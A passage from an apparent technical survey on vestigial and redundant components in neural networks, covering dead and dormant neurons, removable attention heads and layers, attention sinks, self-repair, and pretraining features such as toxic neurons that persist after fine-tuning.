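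Rnj-1, a model with 8.3 billion weights, had 5,633 dead neurons out of 524,288, or about 1 per cent. Almost all were in the early layers, and the share of neurons that were dead stayed below 0.1 per cent after the tenth layer. Laguna-XS.2, a model with 33.4 billion weights, begins with one ordinary MLP block, where about 28.6 per cent of the 8,192 neurons were dead. In both models, more than 99 per cent of the dead neurons were dead on all four data sets, which covered ordinary web text, code and mathematics.

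The later layers of Laguna-XS.2 use small expert networks, only some of which process each token. The researchers found no dead neurons there. They expected this because the experts' incoming matrices have fewer rows than columns, and Muon gives every row of such a matrix an update of the same size. But dead neurons are rare in later layers anyway, so this result is only weak evidence for the explanation.

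The overlap between data sets makes it unlikely that these neurons specialise in one kind of text, but a neuron that responds strongly to one very rare token could still have a low average. Dewulf and colleagues call their survey of released models preliminary and note that small gradients in a finished model may also come from a feature that has stopped changing because it is fully learned. Ablating the listed neurons together would be a simple further check. Even so, the dead neurons are mostly in the early layers, as they are in OPT and in Wild and Anderson's model, although the activation functions and optimisers differ.

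### Dormant neurons in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network learns by acting and receiving rewards. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) mainly studied DQN, an algorithm that learns to play Atari games by estimating how much future reward each action will bring. Part of the target for each estimate comes from the network's own earlier estimates, so the targets keep changing as the network improves.

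They gave each neuron a score based on its average activation relative to its layer:

s = (neuron's mean |h|) / (layer's average of mean |h|)

A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. In a layer of four neurons with mean activations of 4, 3, 0.95 and 0.05, the layer average is 2, so the last neuron's score is 0.05 / 2 = 0.025. It counts as dormant at τ = 0.1 but not at τ = 0. The first experiments used τ = 0, so only neurons with no activity in the sample counted as dormant. Those neurons were also dead by the definition used for OPT.

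The share of dormant neurons rose steadily as DQN trained. To find the cause, Sokar and colleagues first trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. The number of dormant neurons fell during training when the labels stayed fixed, but jumped each time they shuffled the labels. They then trained DQN on a fixed set of recorded games, so that its inputs no longer depended on its own play. Dormant neurons still accumulated, but their number fell when the researchers also fixed the targets. The changing targets therefore seem to be the main cause.

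The jumps at each shuffle might mean that neurons that helped with the old labels stopped firing once those labels were gone, which would make them good candidates for vestiges. But a shuffle also suddenly raises the loss and so produces large gradients, which could stop neurons from firing whether or not they had been useful. Ablating the same neurons just before a shuffle would distinguish the two explanations.

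Most neurons that became dormant stayed that way, and pruning them during training did not affect the agent's performance. But when Sokar and colleagues trained a DQN network with many dormant neurons to imitate a better agent, the network got worse as training went on, while one with fresh random weights kept improving. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the dormant neurons, because the two networks may also have differed in other ways, such as the size of their weights.

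Resetting the neurons is a more direct test. A method called ReDo periodically gives each dormant neuron new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. If the neuron never fired, this leaves the network's output unchanged. But the neuron can now fire, so its activation h is positive on some examples and the gradient on its outgoing weights, h · (∂L/∂y), is no longer zero. Once those weights are nonzero, the incoming weights receive a gradient too.

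ReDo greatly reduced the number of dormant neurons and improved scores across 17 Atari games. The benefit was greatest when training used many updates per new piece of experience. Ordinary DQN developed more dormant neurons and performed badly under these conditions, while the performance of DQN with ReDo did not collapse. Replacing ReLU with another activation function reduced dormancy only mildly, so zero gradients cannot be the whole cause.

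In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) found that standard networks lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning, when they learn a long series of tasks. The loss was often severe after many tasks but sometimes absent after a few. Many units became dormant, and others became too similar to one another, so dormancy is probably only one of several reasons for the loss. Two methods preserved plasticity, apparently indefinitely. Continual backpropagation keeps resetting a small number of little-used units, and Shrink and Perturb shrinks all the weights and adds a little noise.

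### What dead neurons cost a language model

Removing a ReLU neuron doesn't change the model's output on inputs where the neuron doesn't fire. Keeping a neuron that never fires wastes memory, and also computation unless the software skips zeros. In Cetin and colleagues' models, each neuron has 3 × 2,048 = 6,144 weights. If 30 per cent of the 5,632 neurons in a layer are dead, about 10 million of that layer's weights do nothing.

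A model with dead neurons may also perform worse than it would if those neurons worked. Cetin and colleagues tested this by adding a little random noise, after every training step, to the incoming weights of neurons that never fired. This nearly eliminated dead neurons, but average accuracy on seven tests only rose from 46.2 to 46.6 per cent, and the loss went from 2.297 to 2.298. These differences are too small to show an effect. However, training still penalized activity, and the average number of neurons active on each token stayed at 29, so the revived neurons may have had little chance to contribute.

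Dewulf and colleagues found a larger difference when they modified Muon so that every neuron's row in the update has the same length, which kept neurons from dying. In a model with 340 million weights, this lowered the validation loss from 2.591 to 2.561. Their final optimiser, Aurora, raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 56.0 to 57.2 per cent in a model with 1.1 billion weights, and its advantage in loss grew with the width of the MLP blocks. But equalising the rows also changes the updates of live neurons, so the improvement may not come from keeping the others alive. Applying the change only to neurons that would otherwise die would show how much saving them helps.

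Some neurons that end up dead may be useful at the start of training. Wild and Anderson trained a second model in which each layer had only as many neurons as were firing at the end of an earlier run. The smaller model performed substantially worse, and a similar share of its neurons stopped firing. Its first layer had 7,455 neurons, of which only 1,364 were firing at the end. If the dead neurons in the earlier run had been surplus from the beginning, the smaller model should have used all of its neurons and performed equally well.

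One possible reason is that a wide layer gives training more random starting points, and the neurons that do not become useful stop firing. If so, a neuron could help by being one of those starting points, even if it never lowers the loss itself. But the smaller model also finished with far fewer live neurons, which may be enough to explain its worse performance.

It is unclear whether dead neurons make a language model harder to train further, as dormant neurons seem to do in reinforcement learning. Ordinary pretraining has a fixed target, the next token, and Sokar and colleagues found that the number of dormant neurons fell when targets were fixed. The dead neurons in OPT and in Wild and Anderson's first layer must therefore have another cause, and may not have the same effects. They could still hinder learning if the task later changed. One could test this by resetting a pretrained model's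 dead neurons with ReDo, training the model on a series of new tasks, and comparing it with a copy whose dead neurons had been pruned instead.

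## Attention heads and layers that can be removed at little cost

Researchers have removed large numbers of attention heads and whole layers from trained models with little loss of accuracy. Unlike neurons that never fire, which can be removed without changing the output at all, heads and layers nearly always contribute something. Ablating a finished model does not show whether other parts are compensating for the removed one, or whether it was once more useful.

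### Removing attention heads

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads from two trained transformers. One translated English into French and had 16 heads in each attention layer. The other was BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with 12 heads in each of its 12 layers.

"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" first tests the effect of setting one attention head at a time to zero. The translation model's encoder, which processes the English sentence, has 96 heads. Only 8 of them made a statistically significant difference to the translations when removed, and in 4 of those 8 cases the translations improved. The largest loss was 0.53 points on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. The full model scored 36.05. In BERT, any single layer could be cut down to its best head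 without significant loss.

To decide which heads to remove together, Michel and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a number ξ, normally 1, and measured how sensitive the loss was to it:

importance = average of |∂L/∂ξ|

Without the absolute value, a head with a slope of +0.2 on half the examples and −0.2 on the other half would score zero. Starting with the least important heads, they removed 20 per cent of the translation model's heads and 40 per cent of BERT's with no noticeable damage. Performance dropped sharply when they removed more.

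Heads that can be removed individually with little effect cannot all be removed together. When Michel and colleagues removed 80 per cent of the encoder's heads, the translation score fell to around 30, although hardly any of those heads had mattered on its own. The heads that connect the French output to the English input were even less replaceable. Keeping only the best of these heads in the last layer lowered the score by more than 13 points.

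### Removing deep layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of consecutive layers from language models with between 2.7 and 70 billion weights. They chose each block by how little it turned the residual stream:

d = (1/π) · arccos(x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖))

Here x is the stream entering the block and y is the stream leaving it, both at the last token. The distance d is 0 if the block leaves the stream's direction unchanged and 0.5 if it turns the stream by a right angle. To remove a given number of layers, they cut out the block of that length with the smallest d and connected the layers on either side. They then "healed" the model by briefly fine-tuning it on ordinary web text.

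Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 per cent, stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then suddenly fell to the level of guessing.

| Model | Share of layers removed when accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 family | 45–55% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen family | 20% |

Other measures showed damage much sooner. After healing, the loss on web text rose slowly and steadily with each layer removed. In Llama-2-70B, accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems and on a test of common sense began to fall as soon as any layers were removed. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for storing knowledge. Removing these layers raises the loss that training was meant to lower, so they do not meet the strict definition of a vestige.

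Healing also complicates the result, because the remaining layers might learn to do the missing layers' work. Gromov and colleagues think healing mainly repairs the join. Simply deleting the deepest layers, except the last one, worked badly without healing, but with healing it worked about as well as the more careful method. According to *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), removing a random quarter of the layers and then healing gives nearly the same performance as removing a carefully chosen quarter. Every random quarter is unlikely to consist of useless layers, so a layer isn't necessarily surplus because it can be removed as part of a quarter. The choice of layers matters more when half are removed. The best method then kept a normalised score of 42.2 per cent, compared with 20.5 per cent for random removal.

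### How far language models use their depth

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied newer models, mainly Llama 3.1 70B. They measured the size of each layer's output relative to the stream it is added to. This ratio dropped sharply around the middle of the network and rose again only in the last few layers.

Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time and recorded the effect on later layers. Skipping a layer in the second half hardly affected the model's processing of later tokens, but it affected the prediction at the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. They conclude that the second half of the network refines the current prediction without producing intermediate results for later use. Most of these measurements come from only ten mathematics problems.

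The model did not rely more on its later layers for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues also fitted linear maps between the layers of two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 14 billion weights. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar work over more, smaller steps. A layer that makes one of many small steps can be useful even if removing it barely reduces performance.

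The architecture may explain why the steps become small. Most current models rescale the stream before each layer processes it, but add the layer's output back to the unscaled stream. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that if every layer adds an independent random vector of length 1, the stream's length after L layers is about √L. After 64 layers the length is 8, and adding another vector of length 1 at right angles turns the stream by only about 7 degrees, compared with 45 degrees at the second layer. A late layer could compensate by producing a larger output, but weight decay discourages the large weights this might need.

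Sun and colleagues (2025) call the resulting weakness of late layers the curse of depth. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) restates their argument that very deep layers pass their input on almost unchanged. In its own experiments, layers were less effective and more redundant in deeper models. Adding layers may still help well beyond the depth of ordinary models. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), models with the standard design kept improving up to 256 layers and got worse at 512, although the result at 512 comes from a single run with a learning rate shared by all the designs tested.

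To remedy this, Sun and colleagues divide the rescaled input of layer l by √l, which slows the growth of the stream. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested this method and found that it did not make the models use their later layers more. Interventions on those layers even had smaller effects than in ordinary models. The growth of the stream is therefore probably not the whole explanation.

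### Heads that attend to the first token

Many attention heads give most of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A head's output at each position is

output = Σ αᵢvᵢ

where vᵢ is the value at position i and αᵢ is the share of attention it receives. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token has unusually small values. Its keys are small too, but they point in a direction that matches the queries of later tokens, so it still receives a lot of attention. Suppose the first token gets 97 per cent of a head's attention and has a value of length 0.02, while all other values have length 1. The output then has a length of at most 0.97 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 1, or about 0.05. The head is nearly switched off.

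A head that seems removable may be inactive only on some kinds of text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B that is inactive on Wikipedia articles, where it attends to the first token, but active on computer code. Setting the head's output to zero barely changed the loss on Wikipedia but raised it considerably on code, so a test on ordinary prose alone would have wrongly classified the head as useless.

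Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared twelve ways of finding inactive heads in 14 models. The usual rule counts a head as inactive if its average attention to the first token exceeds a threshold. Their most reliable alternative compares the size of a head's output with the average for its layer:

score = (head's mean output length) / (mean output length of heads in the layer)

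At a threshold of 0.1, a head counts as inactive if its output is less than a tenth of its layer's average. The experiment zeroed every head that a rule selected for each input, and measured how many heads could be removed while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1 per cent of the original. For each model, the table compares the first-token rule with the best of the other eleven.

| Model | First-token rule | Best other rule |
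|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Average of 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

Heads can evidently attend to the first token and still produce a sizeable output, or attend elsewhere and produce almost no output. The 12.2 per cent figure is somewhat optimistic, because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose the best rule for each model using the same benchmark they report results on.

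They also selected heads afresh for every input. In a model with 1,000 heads, switching off 120 on each question does not imply that the same 120 could be removed permanently, because every head might be active on some question. The figure measures how many heads are idle on a given input, whereas Michel and colleagues removed 20 and 40 per cent of heads permanently.

### Why heads would stop contributing

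One explanation of attention sinks starts from the softmax, the function that turns a head's scores into shares of attention:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

A head's attention shares always add up to 1, so it must attend to something even when nothing in the text is relevant. Attention to a token with a tiny value vector adds little to the head's output. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a proposal by Miller (2023) to add a constant to the softmax denominator, which allows all the shares to be small at once. If a head's scores for four tokens are all −3, the ordinary softmax gives each token a share of 0.25. With 1 added to the denominator, each gets about 0.04. On this view, the attention sink arises because the ordinary softmax gives a head no direct way to attend to nothing.

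*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that attention sinks are useful because they prevent over-mixing. Attention mixes information between positions, and too much mixing over many layers can make the positions hard to tell apart. Suppose an early position holds the number 0, a later one holds 8, and each layer moves the later number halfway towards the earlier one. The gap shrinks from 8 to 4, 2 and 1, and after ten layers it is below 0.01. A head that attends to the first token, whose value vector is near zero, leaves the gap almost unchanged.

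The two explanations are compatible. Over-mixing explains why a model benefits when heads abstain, and the softmax can explain why they abstain by attending to a particular token. A model with Miller's softmax might have no sinks, but its heads could still avoid over-mixing by giving every token a small weight.

Zeroing a dormant head can't show whether its dormancy is useful, because the head was already adding almost nothing. A better test would stop the head from attending to the first token and force it to mix in other positions. Removing the special token that marks the beginning of a text comes close to this test, and *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* cites evidence from Barbero and colleagues that removing it can substantially harm models trained to rely on it. The attention sink at the first token may therefore matter even where many of the heads that use it could be removed.

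### Self-repair

The main objection to calling a removable head useless is self-repair, the compensation by other components that *The Hydra Effect* found.

Suppose the right answer competes with nine wrong ones, each with a logit of 0. Head A adds 4 to the right answer's logit. Head B adds whatever is needed to bring that logit up to 4, so it adds nothing while A is working. If the right answer's logit is z, its probability is eᶻ/(eᶻ + 9), and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

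| Heads removed | From A | From B | Right answer's logit | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.15 |
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.15 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.15 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.30 |

Removing either head alone leaves the loss unchanged, but removing both raises it by 2.15. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found that the compensation is usually partial in practice. If B could restore only 3 of the missing 4, removing A would raise the loss by 0.22 to 0.37. That increase is about a tenth of the increase from removing both heads.

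Some apparent compensation occurs because a later layer suppresses an answer less, not because a backup takes over. *The Hydra Effect* also found that late MLP layers reduce the logit of the model's current top answer. Suppose that answer has a logit of 2 from other sources, an attention layer adds 4, and a late MLP layer halves the total to 3. Without the attention layer, the MLP layer halves 2 to 1, so removing a contribution of 4 lowers the result by only 2.

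It is not obvious why training would produce a head like B. Without dropout, A is always present during training, so a backup does not reduce the loss on inputs where A works. B may do the same job on inputs that A handles badly. Or B may have done the job first and stopped when A developed, which would make B vestigial even though it could still do the job if A were removed. Ablating B at a checkpoint from before A formed would show which explanation is right.

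### Units with no effect and units that duplicate others

*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prunable units, whose deletion hardly changes the network's output, from duplicates, whose activity is a linear combination of the activities of other units in the same layer. The paper calls duplicates "redundant", but removing one may change the output considerably. So far, this report has used "redundant" for components that can be removed with little effect.

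Their constructions show that either property can occur without the other. Suppose a small network's last hidden unit has activity u and an output weight of 2, so the network outputs 2u. The table gives three ways to add a second unit without changing the output.

| Second unit's activity | Output weights | Is the second unit prunable? | Is it a duplicate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 2 and 0 | Yes | Yes |
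| v, unrelated to u | 2 and 0 | Yes | No |
| u | 6 and −4 | No | Yes |

If u is 3, the third network computes 18 − 12 = 6. Deleting its second unit changes the output to 18, so an ablation would make that unit look essential. But one could delete it harmlessly by also changing the first unit's weight from 6 to 2. Comparing the units' activities reveals duplicates that ablation can miss, but it doesn't identify a unit like v, which ablation finds because removing it has no effect.

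Casper and colleagues trained image classifiers of different widths and counted their prunable and duplicate units. In ImageNet networks, doubling the width multiplied the number of prunable units by 3.2 to 3.9 and the number of duplicates by 1.8 to 2.2. The count of prunable units is generous because it allows up to 20 per cent of the predicted labels to change. In AlexNet, a convolutional network, small starting weights tended to produce prunable units, while larger ones tended to produce duplicates. Weight decay and dropout had only modest effects. The dependence on width and starting weights suggests that many of these units were surplus from the start of training, though the study did not follow individual units through training.

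Duplication can also be spread over a whole layer. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, took the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fitted a new linear classifier for CIFAR-10 to its outputs. A classifier using a random 20 per cent of the 2,048 neurons came within 5 per cent of the full layer's accuracy. Many different random subsets work, so no particular set of neurons is the unnecessary one. The number of neurons that can be removed also depends on the task. The classifier could lose 90 per cent of them on CIFAR-10 and keep 90 per cent of the full layer's accuracy, but it could lose only 20 per cent for the same result on a data set with 102 kinds of flower.

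Which layers a network can do without also depends on the training method. In *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024) compared fifty ResNet-50 models trained on the same images by different methods. They reset one layer at a time to random weights and measured the change in the model's predictions on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Resetting one convolutional layer produced an average change of 36 per cent across the models, but a change of 95 per cent in a model trained with a particular kind of altered image. No layer was dispensable in all fifty models.

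### Whether any of these parts are vestigial

None of these experiments shows that a removable head or layer is vestigial. Most test only fully trained models, and the few that include earlier stages of training do not rule out other explanations.

The deep layers of language models are poor candidates for vestigial structures, because removing them raises the loss and because their weakness may date from the start of training. Csordás and colleagues point out that with random starting weights, all layers produce outputs of about the same size, so the late layers already change the accumulated residual stream proportionally less than the early ones do.

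Image classifiers give some evidence about when layers become removable. Masarczyk and colleagues (2023) found that the later layers of many classifiers add little to accuracy once the earlier ones have separated the classes. The boundary between the two groups of layers appears early in training and then persists, which suggests that the later layers had little time to become useful and then stop being useful. Building on this finding, Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026), in *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, removed the later layers partway through training, attached a simple classifier, and continued training. The smaller networks were about as accurate as the full ones.

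Michel and colleagues come closest to showing that heads lose importance during training. They trained a smaller translation model and repeated the pruning experiment at different epochs. In the first two epochs, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, which suggests that most heads mattered about equally. From epoch 10, they could remove up to 40 per cent of the heads and keep 85 to 90 per cent of the translation score.

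But a head's share of the score can fall even if the number of points it adds stays the same. A head that adds 1 point accounts for 20 per cent of the score when the model scores 5, and about 3 per cent when the model scores 30. To check whether heads really contribute less later in training, one could take the heads that are dispensable at the end, remove the same heads at epoch 2, and compare how many points the model loses in each case.

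Heads that attend to the first token may be better candidates. In the Pythia model described earlier, this group kept gaining heads during training and lost none. Some of the later members may have had a different function before they joined. They would be vestiges if removing them at an earlier checkpoint raised the loss, but removing them together from the finished model did no harm on prose, code or any other kind of text.

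## Pretraining features that survive fine-tuning

Researchers seldom know whether a removable head or layer was ever more useful than it is now. Fine-tuning makes this easier to establish because it changes the task. A feature that helped a model predict web pages may not help once the model is fine-tuned only on arithmetic problems. If the feature is still present but removing it would not increase the fine-tuning loss, it meets the strict definition of a vestige for that task.

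### Unused, suppressed or still in use

A pretraining feature that survives fine-tuning may be unused, suppressed or still needed. Suppose a pretrained model has a feature that detects sarcasm. If the model is fine-tuned to name the language of a review, the feature may be unused, still responding to sarcastic reviews without affecting the answer. If the model is fine-tuned to reply politely, another component may suppress the feature, either by cancelling its push towards a sarcastic reply or by keeping it from activating. If the new task is to judge whether a review is favourable, the model still needs the feature.

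A pretraining feature that survives fine-tuning is vestigial if it is unused, but not if the model needs or suppresses it. Deleting a needed feature would raise the loss. Deleting a suppressed feature would usually change the output too, either because the component that cancelled it would now overshoot or because the suppression was incomplete. The model's answers alone don't reveal whether a feature is unused or well suppressed, since it has no visible effect on them in either case.

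### Counting letters after fine-tuning

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, looked for abilities left over from pretraining in small models whose training they controlled completely. Some of the models came from Tracr, a library that turns a hand-written program into transformer weights, so the mechanism is known exactly. The others learned from random strings of letters generated by a formal grammar. Each string came with markers naming a task and a letter, such as "count" and "a".

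In the main experiment, the model learned in pretraining to count letters, mostly the letter a. Only 0.1, 10 or 30 per cent of the counting examples involved counting b. Fine-tuning then trained the model only on counting b, at a tenth or a hundredth of the average pretraining learning rate.

Jain and colleagues also planted a shortcut in some of the fine-tuning data by making the number of b's exactly one more than the number of a's:

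count of b = count of a + 1

A model pretrained to count a's can appear to count b's by adding 1 to its old count, which works only when a string has exactly one more b than a's. On a string with four a's and five b's, it correctly answers 5, but on a string with four a's and seven b's, it still answers 5. When b had been rare in pretraining, the fine-tuned models did well only on strings where this shortcut held. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. If f is the old ability and g is the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)).

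To show that the old ability was still there, they first trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts one fact from a network's activations. In most settings, it predicted the number of a's about as accurately from the fine-tuned model as from the pretrained one. Its accuracy dropped only when b had been rare in pretraining and fine-tuning used the higher learning rate.

They then searched for the neurons whose removal would most improve the fine-tuned model at counting a. When the learning rate was lower and b had been rare in pretraining, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's earlier accuracy at counting a, and its accuracy at counting b fell correspondingly. Removing so few neurons could hardly create a counting mechanism, so the mechanism must have been largely intact, with those neurons altering its result.

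Lastly, they trained the fine-tuned models to count a again. For comparison, they took a model that had learned to count b in pretraining and trained it to count a for the first time.

| Starting model | Steps needed to count a accurately |
|---|---|
| Old ability, b common in pretraining | 100–1,000 |
| Old ability, b rare in pretraining | 3,000 |
| No earlier ability to count a | 4,500, and only at the higher learning rate |

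The comparison model could already count, so a general ability to count letters does not fully explain the other models' head start. When b had been rare, the head start was modest, and the models needed a third fewer steps.

The models that learned the shortcut still use the old count to produce the new answer, so the surviving ability is not vestigial in them. The models whose fine-tuning data had no shortcut are better candidates, because the number of a's did not help with the new task, yet a probe could usually still read it. But some of the components that count a's may also count b's, since the model uses a marker to determine which letter to count. One could test for a vestige by identifying the components that the pretrained model needs for a but not for b, removing them after fine-tuning, and checking that the loss on b stays the same. Jain and colleagues do not report such a test.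 Testing the Tracr models would not settle the question, because someone wrote their old ability into the weights as a program, so it never lowered a loss during training.

### Stories without a twist

The same researchers ran a more realistic version with language models that write short stories. Pretraining taught the models to include requested features, such as a bad ending or a twist, and fine-tuning taught them not to write twists. After fine-tuning at the lower learning rate, a probe for twists worked nearly as well as before. The higher rate removed somewhat more of the information.

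Retraining the models on twists lowered the loss within 30 to 300 steps to a level that models without twists in their pretraining never reached. Before this retraining, four of the six fine-tuned models still wrote twists in 31 to 69 per cent of their stories, as counted by a classifier, so fine-tuning had not stopped the behaviour in those models. The other two are the fairest comparison because they started at 12 per cent, the same as the control model with no twists in its pretraining.

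| Steps of retraining | First model | Second model | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% | 81% |

These percentages probably come from very few stories. Each is a rounded multiple of 1/16, which suggests samples of 16. If so, the gap after 30 steps is two to four stories, and the loss is the stronger evidence that the ability survived.

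### Information that the task does not need

A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain some information, but not that the network uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this with a task in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

Researchers made a version of the training data in which the main verbs of both sentences in each example were always in the past tense, so tense could not help the model choose an answer. They did the same for the number of the subject and of the object, keeping only singular ones. Then they trained probes to read each property from the model's representation of a sentence, using separate sentences in which that property varied.

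The researchers repeated the experiment, starting some models with word embeddings pretrained on a large body of text and others with random ones. The table gives the probes' accuracy for one of the networks, an LSTM, which reads a sentence word by word. Guessing scores 50 per cent. The training sets in each comparison were the same size.

| Word embeddings | Property in the training data | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
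|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Varies | 82.9% | 79.5% | 76.1% |
| Pretrained | Constant | 82.8% | 78.8% | 75.5% |
| Random | Varies | 63.8% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| Random | Constant | 63.1% | 69.1% | 63.8% |

How accurately a probe could detect a property depended little on whether the task could use that property, and much more on the starting embeddings. With tense held constant, the probe scored 33 points above chance when the model started with pretrained embeddings and 13 points above chance when it started with random ones. Most of the detectable information about tense therefore came from pretraining.

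This nearly demonstrates an unused feature that survived a change of task, but there are two problems. Ravichander and colleagues sorted the sentences with automatic rules that agreed with existing tense labels only 89 per cent of the time, so their selection probably included some sentences in other tenses. Information about tense may also be hard to separate from the rest of a verb's embedding, which the model needs. Erasing only the tense information and checking the model's accuracy would address both problems.

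A probe can also detect information that was never useful to the network. Ravichander and colleagues used an artificial task in which the right answer depended only on whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, and a probe could detect its presence well above chance. Networks with smaller representations retained less of this information. It is a by-product rather than a vestige, because it never lowered the loss.

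Similarly, the probe of the letter-counting models shows that the number of a's was still in the activations, and the pruning experiment shows that the model could still use it, but neither shows that the old count was unused.

### Toxic text after preference training

A feature that fine-tuning suppresses can remain in the weights almost unchanged. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined how GPT2-medium, a language model with 24 layers, came to write less toxic text. They trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred and one not. For each pair, the loss is

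loss = −log σ(β log P − β log N)

P is the probability the model now assigns to the preferred continuation, divided by the probability the original model assigned to it. N is the same ratio for the other continuation. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the ratios affect the loss. Before training, P and N are both 1, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 1 and training raises P to 2 and lowers N to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.22.

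Lee and colleagues looked in the model's MLP layers, which use GELU, a smooth function similar to SiLU, for individual neurons that promote toxic text. They trained a probe that distinguished toxic comments from harmless ones with 94 per cent accuracy, then searched for neurons whose outgoing weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. These neurons most strongly promoted insults and obscenities. Subtracting one such neuron's outgoing weights from the residual stream at the last layer lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text.

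DPO lowered the score to 0.208 but hardly changed the weights. Lee and colleagues compared each parameter vector before and after training and found cosine similarities above 0.99 throughout the model (1 means the two vectors point in the same direction). The average length of the difference was below 0.00001, except in the matrix that produces the logits, where it was below 0.001. The outgoing weights of the toxic neurons changed as little as everything else.

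After fine-tuning, these neurons fired less strongly because the residual stream reaching them had shifted in a direction that reduced its match with their incoming weights. Tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers, most of them inactive on these prompts, caused the shift. An inactive GELU neuron usually still outputs a small negative number, so a change in its outgoing weights reaches the stream with the sign reversed. Suppose 10,000 such neurons each output −0.1, and training changes the outgoing weights of each by −0.001 along some direction. Each neuron then adds 0.0001 to the stream along that direction, and together they move it by 1. If that lowers a toxic neuron's weighted sum from 0.5 to −0.5, the neuron nearly stops contributing.

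The toxic neurons are suppressed rather than vestigial. Their average activation fell, but the model still wrote some toxic text after training, so the suppression was probably incomplete. When the neurons fire, they raise the probability of words that the preference data discourage, which works against the DPO objective. The rest of the network compensates for this, and deleting the neurons might well lower the DPO loss. They would still lower the original pretraining loss on web pages that contain such words.

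The adjustment also consisted of small, widely spread changes, whereas the wrappers in the letter-counting models depended mostly on a handful of neurons. Lee and colleagues suspect that it took this form because preference training, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, discourages departures from the original model. They studied one fairly small model and one kind of unwanted behaviour, so other models may suppress features in other ways.

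### One dictionary for two models

To see how many features survive fine-tuning in general, researchers can compare the base model, which has only had pretraining, with the chat model made from it by further training on conversations and instructions. A crosscoder does this with a single dictionary of features for both models. Each feature j has one activation fⱼ, which depends on the input x, and two vectors, one for each model:

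base stream ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) · dⱼ(base) + constant

chat stream ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) · dⱼ(chat) + constant

The crosscoder learns activations and vectors that reconstruct both streams accurately with few features active at a time. A feature that matters in both models needs two long vectors. If it matters only in the chat model, its base vector can shrink to nothing. The usual measure compares the two lengths:

Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / max(‖d(chat)‖, ‖d(base)‖))

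Δ is 0 when the chat vector is zero, 0.5 when the two vectors are equally long, and 1 when the base vector is zero. If the chat vector has length 3 and the base vector has length 0.3, Δ is 0.95.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained two crosscoders, each with 73,728 features, on the middle layer of both Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The older design, L1, penalises a feature's activation multiplied by the combined length of its two vectors. The other, BatchTopK, instead fixes the average number of active features, here at 100.

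| Features | Δ | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base only | 0–0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4–0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat only | 0.9–1 | 3,176 | 134 |

About 73 per cent of the L1 features and 85 per cent of the BatchTopK features were shared. The figure was 89 per cent in a smaller crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had trained independently on the same two models. The share evidently depends on the crosscoder, but it is large in all three cases.

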